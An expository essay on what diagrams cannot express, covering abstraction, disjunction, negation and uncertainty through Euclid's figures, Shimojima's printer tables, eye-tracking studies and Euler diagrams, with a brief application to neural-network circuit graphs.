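# What diagrams cannot easily say: abstraction, "or", "not" and uncertainty, from Euler circles to neural circuit graphs

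## What it means for a diagram to say too much or too little

A diagram is a drawing whose layout carries information. Circles inside circles stand for groups within groups, arrows run from causes to effects, and the rows of a table line up the things being compared. Researchers who study diagrams formally treat them as *representation systems*, which are kinds of diagram or language together with the rules for what one may draw or write and what it means. Ordinary sentences also form such a system, and much of the research compares them with diagrams. One difference that comes up repeatedly is that a writer can leave a matter open by not mentioning it, whereas a person drawing has to put each line and circle somewhere, and its position may amount to a claim.

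The oldest example comes from geometry. Any triangle drawn on paper is acute, right or obtuse (its largest angle is under, exactly or over 90 degrees), and its sides have particular lengths. But a proof in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook of about 300 BCE, has to hold for every triangle, so the reader needs some justification for generalizing from the drawn triangle to all the others.

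### The general triangle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) uses proposition 16 of Euclid's first book to illustrate the problem. According to this proposition, if one extends a side of a triangle, the exterior angle is larger than either of the interior angles opposite it. Euclid takes a triangle ABC and extends BC to a point D. He marks the midpoint E of AC, draws a line from B through E to F so that EF equals BE, and joins F to C. Triangles ABE and CFE then have two pairs of equal sides with equal angles between them, so they are congruent, and the angle at A equals angle ECF. Angle ACD is larger than angle ECF, so it is also larger than the angle at A.

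Proclus, who wrote a commentary on the *Elements* in the fifth century CE, held that geometers use a figure only as an example of its kind. If a geometer bisects a right angle but the proof never uses the fact that it is right, the result covers every angle with straight sides. George Berkeley made much the same point in 1710. He said that the geometer always has some particular triangle in view, but the proof contains "not the least mention" of its particular details.

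Leibniz had gone further in 1704. He held that a proof depends only on definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and would still hold without the figure. Nineteenth-century mathematicians made this their standard, and by that standard the general triangle poses no problem, because the figure has no part in the proof. But this does not describe what Euclid does. Nothing in his text supports the step from angle ECF to the larger angle ACD. The reader has to see in the figure that ECF lies inside ACD. Proclus and Berkeley also have some difficulty here, since the proof does use something about the figure, and they offer no test for which details are safe to use.

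The philosopher Ken Manders supplied one in *The Euclidean Diagram*, written in 1995 and published in 2008. He calls an attribute of a figure *co-exact* if it survives at least a small continuous movement of the lines in any direction, as when one region lies inside another or two lines cross. He calls an attribute *exact* if the slightest change can destroy it, as with the equality of two angles. Manders observed that Euclid's proofs take only co-exact attributes from the figure and every exact claim from the text. In proposition 16, the smallest shift of the line CF destroys the equality of the angles at A and C, which Euclid proves in words, but angle ACF stays inside angle ACD. The restriction is practical because hand-drawn figures are rough, and two readers can agree by looking on whether one angle contains another, but not on whether two angles are equal.

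This only partly answers the question about generality. All bare triangles have the same co-exact attributes, but a proof usually adds lines, which can make those attributes differ. A perpendicular dropped from the top corner of an acute triangle lands on the opposite side, but in an obtuse triangle it may land outside, on the extension of that side. A difference in angle, which the reader had to ignore, has then produced a difference in containment, which the reader may use. Formal systems for Euclid's diagrams deal with this in different ways. Nathaniel Miller's FG requires the user to produce every case that a construction could lead to, and accepts only what holds in all of them. John Mumma's Eu uses a single drawing, but the user may read from it only those facts about the added lines that the system's rules have established. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and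 Mumma, 2008) uses no drawing and defines the diagram as the co-exact information a drawing should carry.

*On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid's Elements book I* (2022) challenges Manders's distinction between exact and co-exact properties. It keeps a figure unchanged, varies the assumptions about the space around it, and gets different answers about both whether circles meet, which is co-exact, and whether lines are parallel, which is exact. The two circles in Euclid's first proposition cross in the ordinary plane, but they have no point in common in a plane that contains only points with rational coordinates, because the crossing would need the square root of 3. Anyone working in the ordinary plane can still read figures as Manders describes, but the figure alone does not determine what one may infer from it.

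### Free rides and forced details

The same issues arise outside geometry, with much simpler drawings. Recanati (2008), in *Hybrid Reasoning and the Future of Iconic Representations*, uses the example of three people on a bench, with Ann to the left of Gaston and Gaston to the left of Isabel. Someone who has these facts as sentences needs a further rule to conclude that Ann sits to the left of Isabel: if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C. Someone who writes the letters A G I in a row can see the conclusion, because the same rule holds for positions on paper. Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *Surrogate reasoning*, named this a *free ride*, meaning a conclusion that appears in a diagram as a by-product of drawing the premises, without a separate inference.

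Now suppose we know only that Ann and Isabel both sit to the left of Gaston. The English sentence fits two seating orders. This is *abstraction*, leaving a matter open so that one representation fits many possible situations. The row of letters has to read A I G or I A G, and either one shows who sits on the far left, which we don't know. This is *over-specificity*, which means that a system cannot express some piece of information without also expressing something that does not follow from it. The person drawing the row can claim too much by picking an order, or too little by leaving Isabel out.

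Leaving her out is also risky, because many readers would take the row A G to mean that nobody else is on the bench. They would be applying the *closed-world assumption*, the rule that whatever is not shown is false. A railway timetable depends on this rule, but it shouldn't be applied to a list of known witnesses, because there may be others.

Over-specificity is better regarded as a feature of particular systems than of pictures and mental images in general, which is how Berkeley and Hume regarded it. Shimojima (2002) traces the idea back to them in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*. Recanati (2004), in *Raisonner avec des diagrammes*, points out that a picture can leave the order of two people open if Ann is drawn in front of them from an angle at which she hides how they stand to each other. Recanati also separates two things that the triangle example combines. Berkeley's point concerns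 a single property. A painter cannot show that a hat has a colour without giving it a definite colour, though a speaker can simply call the colour "interesting". Over-specificity also extends to properties that the maker was not trying to represent, as when a painter who cares only about the colour must also decide on the brim.

### Stenning and Oberlander's theory

In *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), the cognitive scientists Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander used this limitation to explain why diagrams help. They proposed that graphical representations are easier to process because they limit abstraction. They called the limit *specificity*. In a system that has it, every drawing that a reader can interpret must settle information of some class, as every row of letters settles who sits where. Their reasoning is roughly that finding out whether a statement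 follows from some premises means, in principle, checking it against every situation the premises allow. If a drawing fits a single situation, there is one case to check. Stenning and Oberlander took diagrams and sentences to be logically equivalent, so that both support the same conclusions, but to differ in how much work it takes to reach them.

The theory sorts representation systems into three classes by how much a user can leave open. Recanati's example is Mastermind, a game in which one player must discover a hidden row of five coloured pegs. In a *minimal abstraction* system, each representation fits exactly one situation, which logicians call a *model*. The row B B Y Y R (blue, blue, yellow, yellow, red) describes only one arrangement of pegs, so covering *n* possibilities takes *n* rows.

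A *limited abstraction* system has extra symbols that stand for more than one value. With a dash for a peg of unknown colour, B B – Y R covers as many rows as there are colours. In a table whose cells hold 0 or 1, each blank that means "either" doubles the number of models the table fits, so a table with *m* blanks fits 2^*m* of them. But the blanks cannot depend on one another. Two blank cells allow 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose we know that exactly one of the two cells is 1, which leaves only 01 and 10. The table cannot show this, because filling in either cell rules out one of those two possibilities, and leaving both blank also allows 00 and 11.

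In an *unlimited abstraction* system, the user can state the dependence with an equation inside a cell, as in a spreadsheet, or with a remark next to the table, such as "the second cell is 1 if and only if the first is 0". In *Abstraction, Visualisation and Graphical Proof*, Pineda, Lee and Garza distinguish limited from unlimited systems by their *key*, which is what a reader has to know to interpret the marks. A terminological key gives the values a symbol can take regardless of the other symbols ("a dash stands for any colour"). An assertional key relates symbols to each other ("X is 1 if Y equals Z"). Limited systems have only terminological keys. With assertional keys, there is no limit on what a user can leave open, but the reader has to work things out, as with sentences. Stenning and Oberlander class language as unlimited and most diagram systems as limited.

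So the class of a drawing depends on its key as well as its marks. A table with blank cells is minimal if a blank means 0 and limited if it means "unknown". The difference is whether we make the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is absent as false. Pineda and colleagues report a comparison between minimal systems and the "vivid" databases that the computer scientist Hector Levesque described in 1988. Such a database holds only simple facts about named things and makes the closed-world assumption, so a computer can answer questions about it efficiently. Adding "or" and categories that contain other categories brings it to roughly the level of a limited system.

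It is less clear that specificity distinguishes diagrams from other notations. A Mastermind row is a string of letters, and Pineda and colleagues count the sum 111 + 11 = 11111, where each 1 is a tally stroke, as a minimal system. Recanati objects that the theory leaves out the most obvious fact about diagrams, that they have two dimensions, and cites Perry and Macken's view that it matters more to have all the information about an object in one place. This seems right as an objection to defining diagrams by their specificity. It is a weaker objection to the claim about effort, which concerns the number of cases a reader has to consider in any notation, drawn or written.

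### Three complaints

People who say that a diagram "can't show" something may mean different faults, and each fault takes different evidence to establish.

Sometimes the system cannot express the claim. On a Mastermind row without the dash, nobody can record that the middle peg is blue or red while leaving open which. This follows from the rules, under which every permitted row gives the middle peg one colour, so practice on the reader's part cannot change it. The usual workaround is to draw several diagrams and check a conclusion against each. As Recanati notes, that gives up a main attraction of the method, which was to have all the consequences on one page.

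More often the claim becomes expressible once someone adds a convention, such as the dash, or a line between two marks that means "one or the other". Oberlander, Cox and Stenning (1996) stress this in *Proof styles in multimodal reasoning*, even though two of them had built their theory on the limits of graphics. They argue that over-specific drawings make inference simple, but that the diagram systems people use have ways to leave things open, which make them expressive enough to be useful. Many working systems can therefore express "or". But a sign that links alternatives comes with rules for turning one diagram into another, and the reader must work out what a plainer drawing would have shown at a glance.

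Only a study of readers can show whether they find the result hard. The evidence from the 1990s is thinner than the popularity of diagrams would suggest. Scaife and Rogers (1996), in *External cognition*, reviewed research on diagrams, animation and virtual reality and concluded that little was known about the cognitive value of any of them. Stenning (1999), in *The cognitive consequences of modality assignment for educational communication*, reviewed comparisons between logic courses taught with sentences and with graphics, and found that the effect of the method depended substantially on the student's aptitude, which nobody could have learned from the rules of the notation. Students can also be confused by a system that has a sign for "or", so their confusion does not show that the system lacks one.

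All three complaints apply to a kind of drawing now used in artificial intelligence research. A neural network, such as the one behind a chatbot, turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers who want to know how it reaches an answer look for *features*. A feature is a direction (a fixed pattern across many of the numbers) or a single unit in the network's activity that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French. A *circuit* is a part of the computation that, on the researchers' account, produces a given behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A *circuit graph* shows a circuit, with nodes for the features or other components and arrows, also called edges, for the influence of one on another. A full drawing would be unreadable, so researchers usually leave out the weakest influences,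 and a missing arrow may mean that there is no influence or only that it was too small to keep. Two arrows into one node look the same whether the node needs both inputs or either would do. An arrow measured on a single sentence, perhaps with a good deal of error, looks as solid as one that holds for every sentence the researchers could have tried.

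## A feature table: why easy inference and forced detail come together

Free rides and over-specificity tend to occur in the same kinds of diagram. The artificial intelligence researcher Aaron Sloman described a trade-off of this sort in 1971, and in 1990 the logicians Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy observed that graphics are good at expressing "and" but poor at expressing "or". Shimojima asked in 2002 whether a single property of a representation system could explain both effects. He looked for it in a very simple diagram, a table of printers and their functions.

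The table has a row for each of six ink-jet printers and a column for each of six functions, F1 to F6, such as printing on A3 paper. A circle in a cell means the printer has the function, and a blank means it doesn't. The rules allow nothing else in a cell and require every printer and function to appear.

### A conclusion from an empty column

Suppose we learn that printer A has only functions F1 and F3, B has only F3 and F4, and C has only F1, F3 and F6. Entering these facts gives the following rows.

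| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ○ | | ○ | | | |
| B | | | ○ | ○ | | |
| C | ○ | | ○ | | | ○ |

The column under F2 is empty, so none of the three printers has F2. Someone working from the sentences would have to check that F2 is absent from each printer's list and combine the three results. Someone who fills in the table gets the same conclusion without thinking about F2, so the conclusion is a free ride. The full column under F3 likewise shows that all three printers have F3.

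The system's rules give a meaning only to single cells. But a reader who knows that a blank means a printer lacks a function can work out that an empty column means no printer has that function. Shimojima calls this *derivative meaning*. Comparisons between rows have it too: if row D has more circles than row E, then printer D has more functions than printer E.

Takemura, Shimojima and Katagiri (2012), in *A Logical Investigation on Global Reading of Diagrams*, calculated how much work a table saves. They imagined a reader who can keep only one fact in mind at a time, and counted the facts this reader would have to look at in the worst case. To find every printer with F2 in an unsorted list, the reader has to go through the whole list, which takes 36 steps for six printers and six functions. In a table, the reader finds the right column among six and then looks down its six cells, which takes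 12 steps. Both contain the same information, so the saving comes entirely from the arrangement.

Questions that compare columns are still laborious. For example, finding every function shared by all printers with F6 takes up to 438 steps with the table and 2,592 with the list, according to Takemura and colleagues' formulas. These figures are worst cases for an idealized reader and leave out the work of drawing up the table, so they are a poor guide to how long a real person would take. But they do suggest that a table makes some consequences of the data much easier to find than others.

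### What the table cannot leave open

Now suppose we know only that exactly two printers have F1. No table can express this alone, because we have to put the two circles in particular cells of the F1 column, which identifies the two printers. We also have to leave each of the other 30 cells blank or put a circle in it, and either choice settles whether some printer has some other function.

Each of the 36 cells can be filled in two ways, so there are 2^36 possible tables, or about 69 billion. The sentence fits 15 × 2^30 of them, about 16 billion or a little under a quarter, because there are 15 ways to choose two printers out of six and the other 30 cells can take any of 2^30 patterns. Anyone who wants to record the sentence in a table has to pick one of those 16 billion.

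The free ride in the previous example has the same problem when we apply the rules strictly. Shimojima illustrates it with a table of three rows, but his system requires a row for every printer. The three facts about A, B and C determine 18 cells and leave the other 18 undecided, so they are consistent with 2^18 (262,144) different tables. If we leave the other three rows blank, we claim that those printers have no functions. A reader who sees that the F2 column is empty might conclude that no printer has F2. This follows from our information for A, B and C but not for the other three printers, and the table doesn't show the difference. Readers of Euclid had a similar difficulty with the drawn triangle.

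### How one match produces both effects

Shimojima's explanation starts from the complete pattern of circles and blanks in a table. Every table has exactly one such pattern, and any of the 2^36 possible patterns can appear in a table. He then describes the printers in the same way, with a complete description that lists whether each printer has each function. Exactly one such description is true of any situation, and each of them could be true if any printer can have any combination of functions. The rules for circles and blanks pair each pattern with exactly one description, so the possible tables match the possible situations one to one.

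"None of A, B and C has F2" leaves other facts open, so it is true in many situations, and we can identify it with the set of all of them. Many tables have blanks in the three cells where rows A, B and C meet column F2. The one-to-one match pairs the set of all such tables with exactly that set of situations, so the reader can take the three blanks to mean that none of the printers has F2.

Comparing the sets of tables that fit the premises and the conclusion explains the free ride. The facts about A, B and C fit 2^18 tables, and the conclusion about F2 fits 2^33, since it settles only three cells. All of the 2^18 tables are among the 2^33, so anyone who enters the three premises automatically produces a table in which the conclusion also holds. Because tables match situations, every situation of the printers that fits the premises also fits the conclusion, which makes the conclusion valid.

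The match also makes tables over-specific. The sentence "Exactly two printers have F1" corresponds to 15 × 2^30 possible tables, each representing a different situation. Under these rules, anyone drawing a table has to choose one of them, and so has to settle details that the sentence leaves open.

The printers are definite. If exactly two of them have F1, then it is some particular two. A table is equally definite, which is why we can rely on it to stand in for the printers when we draw conclusions. But what we know about the printers is often less definite, and then a table is too detailed to represent it.

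In this account, the table is an instance of a more general claim, Shimojima's "constraint hypothesis", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) quotes from his earlier work. Drawings and sentences are physical things, and there are constraints on how people can form them, as there are on the things they represent. The hypothesis is that representations differ in how well they support inference largely because these two sets of constraints match in different ways. Barwise and Shimojima had argued in 1995 that such constraints explain both the advantages and the disadvantages of reasoning with outside aids.

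The reader gets no free ride when the printers are subject to a constraint that the table doesn't match. Suppose one column stands for printing on A3 paper and another for printing on A4, and every printer that can handle A3 can also handle the smaller A4. If B prints on A3, it follows that B prints on A4. But entering a circle in the A3 column does not make one appear in the A4 column, and we could easily draw a table in which B prints on A3 but not on A4. The reader therefore has to remember the fact about paper sizes. Shimojima excludes such cases by assuming that all combinations are possible, an assumption that real products often violate.

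Shimojima's later book, *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials*, analyses over-specificity as the "projection of disjunctive constraints". The printer table has a constraint of this kind. If the F1 column contains exactly two circles, they must be in rows A and B, or A and C, or one of the other 13 pairs of rows, and each pair has its own meaning. The person drawing the table has to choose a pair even when the information doesn't determine which.

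Shimojima expected the 2002 account to extend directly to Euler diagrams, ordinary geometry diagrams and many maps. But he called the one-to-one match only "near-sufficient" for the effects, because people must also notice conditions such as "this column is empty" and have a use for the matching statement about printers. He left the question of why people pick out these conditions to empirical research. He also suggested that systems with both effects are common because users prefer them for their easy inferences and pass them on, but the paper offers no historical evidence for this conjecture.

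Diagrams can also provide free rides without the match. Shimojima's exception is the Venn diagram, which he says offers a good supply of them without serious over-specificity. In a Venn diagram the circles overlap in every possible combination, and the user shades a region to show that it is empty. Leaving a region unshaded leaves open whether it is empty. Easy inference can therefore come with less forced detail than it does in the printer table.

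### A third mark for "unknown"

Allowing cells to be left undecided removes much of the forced detail. Takemura and colleagues define tables of this kind, with one entry for "has it", another for "lacks it", and a blank where there is no information. We can then enter the facts about A, B and C and leave the other three rows blank. When we record that exactly two printers have F1, we can also leave the 30 cells in the other columns blank.

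The F1 column still can't show that exactly two of the six printers have F1 without saying which. If we leave all six cells blank, the table allows 64 combinations, and only 15 of them have exactly two printers with F1. If we mark any printer as having F1, we claim to know one of the two.

Suppose we care only about whether printers A and B have F1. There are four possible situations: both have it, only A has it, only B has it, or neither does. Someone's information about the printers leaves a set of these situations possible, and if the information is consistent, the set contains at least one. There are 2^4 − 1 = 15 such sets. The table has two cells, each with three possible marks, so it has only 3 × 3 = 9 descriptions. It can therefore express nine of the 15 sets but not the other six.

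| What we know about F1 | Situations left open |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B has it | Only A; only B |
| Both have it or neither does | Both; neither |
| At least one has it | Both; only A; only B |
| At most one has it | Only A; only B; neither |
| If A has it, so does B | Both; only B; neither |
| If B has it, so does A | Both; only A; neither |

The first of these is the case of two dependent blanks from the discussion of limited abstraction systems. Like the first, the other five fail because they link the two cells, while each mark concerns only one cell and leaves the other free to vary.

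More kinds of mark would not help. A printer either has a function or lacks it, so a mark on a single cell can only mean "yes", "no" or "either", and three marks already cover these. The gap between the number of descriptions and the number of sets of possibilities also grows quickly with the number of cells. Three cells give 27 descriptions and 255 sets. The whole table of 36 cells gives 3^36 descriptions, about 150 quadrillion, but the number of sets has more than 20 billion digits.

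All of this applies to any diagram whose marks each concern one element, including a graph made of arrows. Takemura and colleagues also consider graphs in which an arrow from a printer to a function means that the printer has the function. A missing arrow could mean "lacks it" or "no information", and the graph alone doesn't show which. They avoid the problem by considering only complete data, and note that a second type of arrow for "lacks it" would also solve it. A missing arrow could then mean "unknown", and the graph would have the same three options as the table. But leaving out two arrows still wouldn't show that exactly one of them belongs there.

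To express linked alternatives, a diagram needs a sign that applies to several elements together, such as a total at the foot of a column. Writing "2" under F1 and leaving the cells blank records only that exactly two printers have F1. Takemura, Shimojima and Katagiri (2014), in *Logical Investigation of Reasoning with Tables*, study this kind of table, using the example of a work schedule. The schedule combines conditions on single cells, such as the days when someone cannot work, with conditions on whole rows and columns, such as how many people each day requires. They conclude that using whole rows and columns makes the reasoning more efficient, and explain the gain in terms of free rides.

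A total leaves some work for the reader. If the total under F1 is 2 and we then learn that A and B both have F1, no other printer can have it. In Shimojima's original table, the other four cells would already have been blank. Here the reader has to count the circles, compare them with the total and fill in the remaining cells. A total also expresses only one kind of link between cells. To show that B has F1 only when C has F4, we need another sign that connects those two cells, or a sentence beside the table.

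### Whether people read whole columns

Shimojima's account depends on readers noticing conditions such as an empty column or a column with exactly two circles. If people always read a table cell by cell and then combined the results, the logical match would still hold but would save them less effort. Shimojima and Katagiri (2010), in *An eye-tracking study of integrative spatial cognition over diagrammatic representations*, tested whether readers can take in a row or column as a unit. They showed 46 students tables of five people and five organizations, in which each cell recorded whether a person belonged to an organization.

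In one task, the students counted the organizations with exactly two members, which meant judging columns. In the other, they counted the people who belonged to exactly two organizations, which meant judging rows. A reader can pick out "exactly two" in a finished table, but nobody can enter that condition by itself in the printer table. Some tables used black and white squares, and others used the letters T and F. The researchers also varied the spacing so that the cells appeared to form columns, rows or neither. Each student had 108 problems to solve. The researchers dropped four students who had not followed the instructions and lost eye data for another ten when equipment failed, which left 32 for the eye-movement results.

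The main measure was how often students' eyes jumped along the columns or rows they had to judge. A student who checks a column cell by cell should make several such jumps in each column. In the column task with squares, students made an average of 1.00 jumps per problem when the spacing made the columns stand out, and 3.48 when it made the rows stand out. Each problem had five columns, so an average of 1.00 means that their eyes usually rested on a column once and moved on to the next. With letters, the averages were 5.01 and 15.68. The row task was similar, with 1.19 jumps for squares when the spacing suited the task and 4.49 when it didn't.

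Some of the effect of spacing may come from how eye movements were measured. The eye tracker's software treated small movements as part of a single look, and in the most tightly spaced tables it registered a jump only if the eyes passed over more than one symbol. Columns stood out when their cells were close together, so the software was most likely to miss movements down a column in those tables. The comparison between squares and letters does not have this weakness, because the layouts were the same. Response times also fit the eye-tracking results. In the column task with squares, students took 2.4 seconds when the columns stood out and 2.9 seconds when the rows did. With letters, they took 5.1 and 7.2 seconds. Accuracy varied less, from 88 to 96 percent across all conditions.

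So people can read a column as a unit, but how easily they do it depends on the marks and the spacing. A table of Ts and Fs has the same logical properties as a table of squares, but the students needed more than twice as long to use it. A designer who wants readers to benefit from free rides has to consider the marks and spacing as well as the rules of the system.

The students in that experiment read finished tables. They did not draw conclusions from premises, which is the task free rides are supposed to help with. Fukaya (2002), in *Things people reason about in diagrammatic reasoning*, a master's thesis that Shimojima supervised, came closer to studying that task. In each of 48 problems, participants heard two premises and a question, such as "A dog is cleaner than a cat", "A pig is dirtier than a cat" and "Is a dog cleaner than a pig?" A diagram on the screen showed only the first premise,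 by the positions of two items. If participants were using the layout to reason, Fukaya expected them to look at the empty spot where the third item would go.

In one class of cases they did, and their eyes moved back and forth between the items on the screen and the spot where the missing one belonged. Fukaya took this as clear evidence that people make hypothetical additions to a diagram and reason from the result. In the other class, their eyes stayed near the middle of the diagram. They could have been reasoning in words, from a purely mental picture, or from the diagram in some way that needs no eye movement. The thesis therefore supports the claim that people can use the constraints of a layout even for a step they never draw, but does not establish that they usually do.

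## Euler circles: conclusions that come free and claims that cannot be avoided

Shimojima expected his account to extend to Euler diagrams, which use circles or other closed curves to represent sets, or groups of things. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler used them in 1768 to illustrate syllogisms, short arguments with two premises about how groups relate. Everything under discussion has a place on the page, which is inside a circle exactly when the thing belongs to that circle's set. One circle inside another therefore means that all members of the inner circle's set belong to the outer circle's set, and two separate circles mean that their sets have no members in common.

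Suppose that in a baking competition every prizewinner is an entrant and no entrant is a judge. Let circle P represent the entrants, Q the prizewinners and R the judges. We draw Q inside P for the first fact and R apart from P for the second. Because Q is inside P, it is also apart from R, so the drawing shows that no prizewinner is a judge. This conclusion is a free ride because we get it without drawing anything more.

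### Euler's three drawings

Euler's diagrams work less well for "some". For "Some A is B" he drew two overlapping circles, but this also puts part of A outside B and part of B outside A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a reader could just as well take the drawing to mean "Some A is not B" or "Some B is not A". Euler seems to have noticed the problem, because he introduced a star to mark a region that has members.

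Euler also had difficulty with the premises "No A is B" and "Some C is A", which imply that some C is not B. Circles A and B have to be separate, and C has to overlap A. The premises leave open how C relates to B, but circle B has to be drawn somewhere, so Euler drew three cases: B apart from C, B inside the part of C that is outside A, and B partly overlapping that part. (C cannot lie wholly inside B, because some of it is in A.) The conclusion holds in all three, since the part of C inside A is always outside B. But someone who saw only the first drawing might wrongly conclude that no C is B, or from only the second that all B are C.

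According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Waszek argued in 2018 that Euler's method needs only one of these three drawings. The reader draws one case and then checks which of its relations would hold in the others. B is always apart from the piece of C inside A, but its relation to the rest of C can vary. The reader has to keep track of which relations hold in every case, because the drawing doesn't mark them. Mumma's system Eu treats Euclid's figures in much the same way.

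John Venn complained in 1881 that Euler's circles show how classes actually relate to each other, rather than "the imperfect knowledge of these relations which we may possess". This is the problem of over-specificity, which Venn addressed with shaded diagrams.

### What a reader can observe

Euler's circles work much better if we don't use them to express "some". Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima (2017), in *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information*, studied Euler diagrams without *existential import*, the rule that every region drawn stands for a set with at least one member. Without the rule, a region may be empty, so two partly overlapping circles show nothing about how the sets relate. Only missing regions carry information. For example, if no part of the page is inside both P and R, no entrant is a judge.

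Their theory starts from "meaning-carrying relationships", which are relationships among the marks on a page that amount to a true or false claim. The sentence "Q is a subset of P" has just one, formed by the whole sentence. An Euler diagram usually has many, because a reader can compare any two of its regions. A statement is *observable from* a representation if one of these relationships expresses it directly and the statement adds nothing to what that relationship means. We can observe from the competition drawing that no prizewinner is a judge, but we have to infer it from the two sentences.

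Suppose two representations have the same meaning, in that they are true in exactly the same situations. An *observational advantage* of the first over the second is a statement that is observable from the first but not from the second. Every free ride is an observational advantage, but a free ride also requires that the original statements be observable from the new representation, as they are when someone translates sentences into a drawing.

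Under the wider definition, sentences can also have advantages over diagrams. Suppose one diagram shows that P and Q are the same set, and a second shows that Q and R have no members in common. The sentences "P equals Q" and "P and R have no members in common" together mean the same as the two diagrams. A reader can observe from the sentences that P and R have no members in common, but has to combine the diagrams to infer it. This advantage is not a free ride, because the sentences do not directly state what the second diagram shows about Q and R.

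The main theorem covers any finite list of statements that one set is inside another or equal to another, where the sets can be combinations such as "entrants who are not prizewinners". For any such list, there is an Euler diagram that has the same meaning and lets a reader observe every consequence about the same sets. Stapleton and colleagues call such a diagram *observationally complete*. A reader of the list itself can observe only the sentences already on it.

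The proof of the theorem starts from the eight regions that three overlapping circles can form, one for each combination of inside and outside. "Every prizewinner is an entrant" rules out the two regions inside Q but outside P. "No entrant is a judge" rules out the two inside both P and R. The diagram consists of the four that remain: entrants without a prize, prizewinners, judges, and everyone else. If some consequence of the two sentences did not show in this diagram, it would require at least one of these four regions to be empty. But if that region contained one person and the others nobody, both sentences would be true and the supposed consequence false, so it could not follow from them.

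A conclusion can be observable in a diagram and still be hard to see. Stapleton and colleagues give an example with five curves, from which a reader can observe that the part of P outside R shares nothing with the part of V outside both R and T, but only by picking out two irregular regions and comparing them. A reader of the sentences can derive the same conclusion in a few short steps from the fact that P and V have no members in common. Drawing the diagram also takes effort. If P and Q are both inside R, and R is inside P, the person drawing has to realize that the curves for P and R must coincide.

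### When every region has to have a member

The 2017 theorem does not cover statements such as "some entrants did not win a prize". One way to include them is to restore existential import, so that drawing a region means it has members and omitting it means it has none. In 2018, Stapleton, Shimojima and Jamnik worked out the drawbacks of doing this in *The Observational Advantages of Euler Diagrams with Existential Import*.

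With existential import, the four regions of the competition drawing mean that there is at least one prizewinner, one entrant who didn't win, one judge, and one person who is none of these. The two original sentences imply none of this, and they would still be true if no cake had won a prize.

According to the 2018 result, a list of statements has an equivalent diagram with existential import if and only if the list settles whether each region is empty. Such a diagram is observationally complete. The proof covers statements that one set is, or is not, inside or equal to another.

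Stapleton and colleagues illustrate the condition with three lists of statements about two sets, P and Q. In the first list, S₁, P is not inside Q and Q is not inside P. S₂ adds that P and Q have no members in common, and S₃ adds that something lies outside both.

| Region | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In P only | Has members | Has members | Has members |
| In Q only | Has members | Has members | Has members |
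| In both | Open | Empty | Empty |
| In neither | Open | Open | Has members |
| Number of diagrams that fit | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Only S₃ has an equivalent diagram, which consists of two separate circles. Someone who knows only S₁ has to decide whether to let the circles overlap, and either choice adds a claim. S₂ is not enough for two separate circles, because part of the page always lies outside them, and with existential import this means that something belongs to neither set.

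When Euler circles carry existential import, each region is like a cell in Shimojima's original printer table, with no way to record doubt. If we drop that assumption, a region is like a blank cell that means "unknown".

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of sets grows. With only two sets, "P is not inside Q" means that the region "in P only" has a member. Adding a third set R splits that region into a part inside R and a part outside it, and the statement now means that at least one of the two parts has a member. This is a *disjunction*, a statement of the form "this or that", even though the sentence doesn't contain the word "or".

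Stapleton and colleagues turn this into a general test, which involves picking one region for each "is not" statement. The statement must be true if that region has a member, and no other statement may have ruled the region out. The list settles everything if at least one such set of picks exists and every such set covers all the remaining regions. For S₁, the picks can only be "in P only" and "in Q only", which leaves two regions uncovered. For S₃, three picks cover the three remaining regions. A list that settles everything therefore needs at least as many "is not" statements as its diagram has regions. A diagram of five sets in which all 32 regions appear would need at least 32, and few people describing a real situation would supply that many.

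The same test applies to Euler's premises. "No A is B" rules out two of the eight regions for A, B and C, and "Some C is A" puts a member in one of the other six. That leaves five regions undecided, so the premises fit 2^5 = 32 diagrams with existential import. Euler's three drawings are among them. They were enough for his purpose because they cover the ways B and C can relate, but each also settles other matters that the premises leave open.

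As an alternative to existential import, Stapleton and colleagues suggest adding a sign for "has a member" and leaving open whether unmarked regions are empty. They conjecture that every finite list of the statements they studied would then have an equivalent diagram, and they expect that diagram to be observationally complete.

### What a flat page rules out

In both theorems, a diagram is formally a list of labels and regions. Whether it can be drawn depends on which shapes we allow. Lemon and Pratt (1997), in *Logical and Diagrammatic Reasoning*, showed that some diagrams of only four sets can't be drawn with circles.

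In Lemon and Pratt's example, students take exams in any combination of algebra, biology, chemistry and divinity. For every three of these subjects, some student takes all three. It does not follow that anyone takes all four, because a different student could take each set of three. But if we draw four circles, one for each subject, so that every three share a region, all four will overlap somewhere. Lemon and Pratt take an overlap to mean that the sets share members, so on their reading the drawing shows a student who takes all four exams.

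The reason is Helly's theorem, which is about *convex* shapes. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as with a circle or an ellipse. By the theorem, in a group of four or more convex shapes on a plane, if every three share a point, then all of them share a single point.

The proof for four shapes starts with a point from each trio's overlap: point 1 in A, B and C; point 2 in A, B and D; point 3 in A, C and D; and point 4 in B, C and D. The points may form the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Suppose one diagonal joins points 1 and 2. Both points are in A and B, so the whole diagonal is too. The other diagonal joins points 3 and 4, which are both in C and D, so it lies in C and D. The diagonals therefore cross at a point in all four shapes. The same argument works for the other pairings. If the points don't form such a figure,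 one of them lies inside the triangle made by the other three, or on its edge. Suppose it is point 4. The other three points are all in A, so the whole triangle is in A, including point 4. Point 4 is also in B, C and D, so it is in all four shapes.

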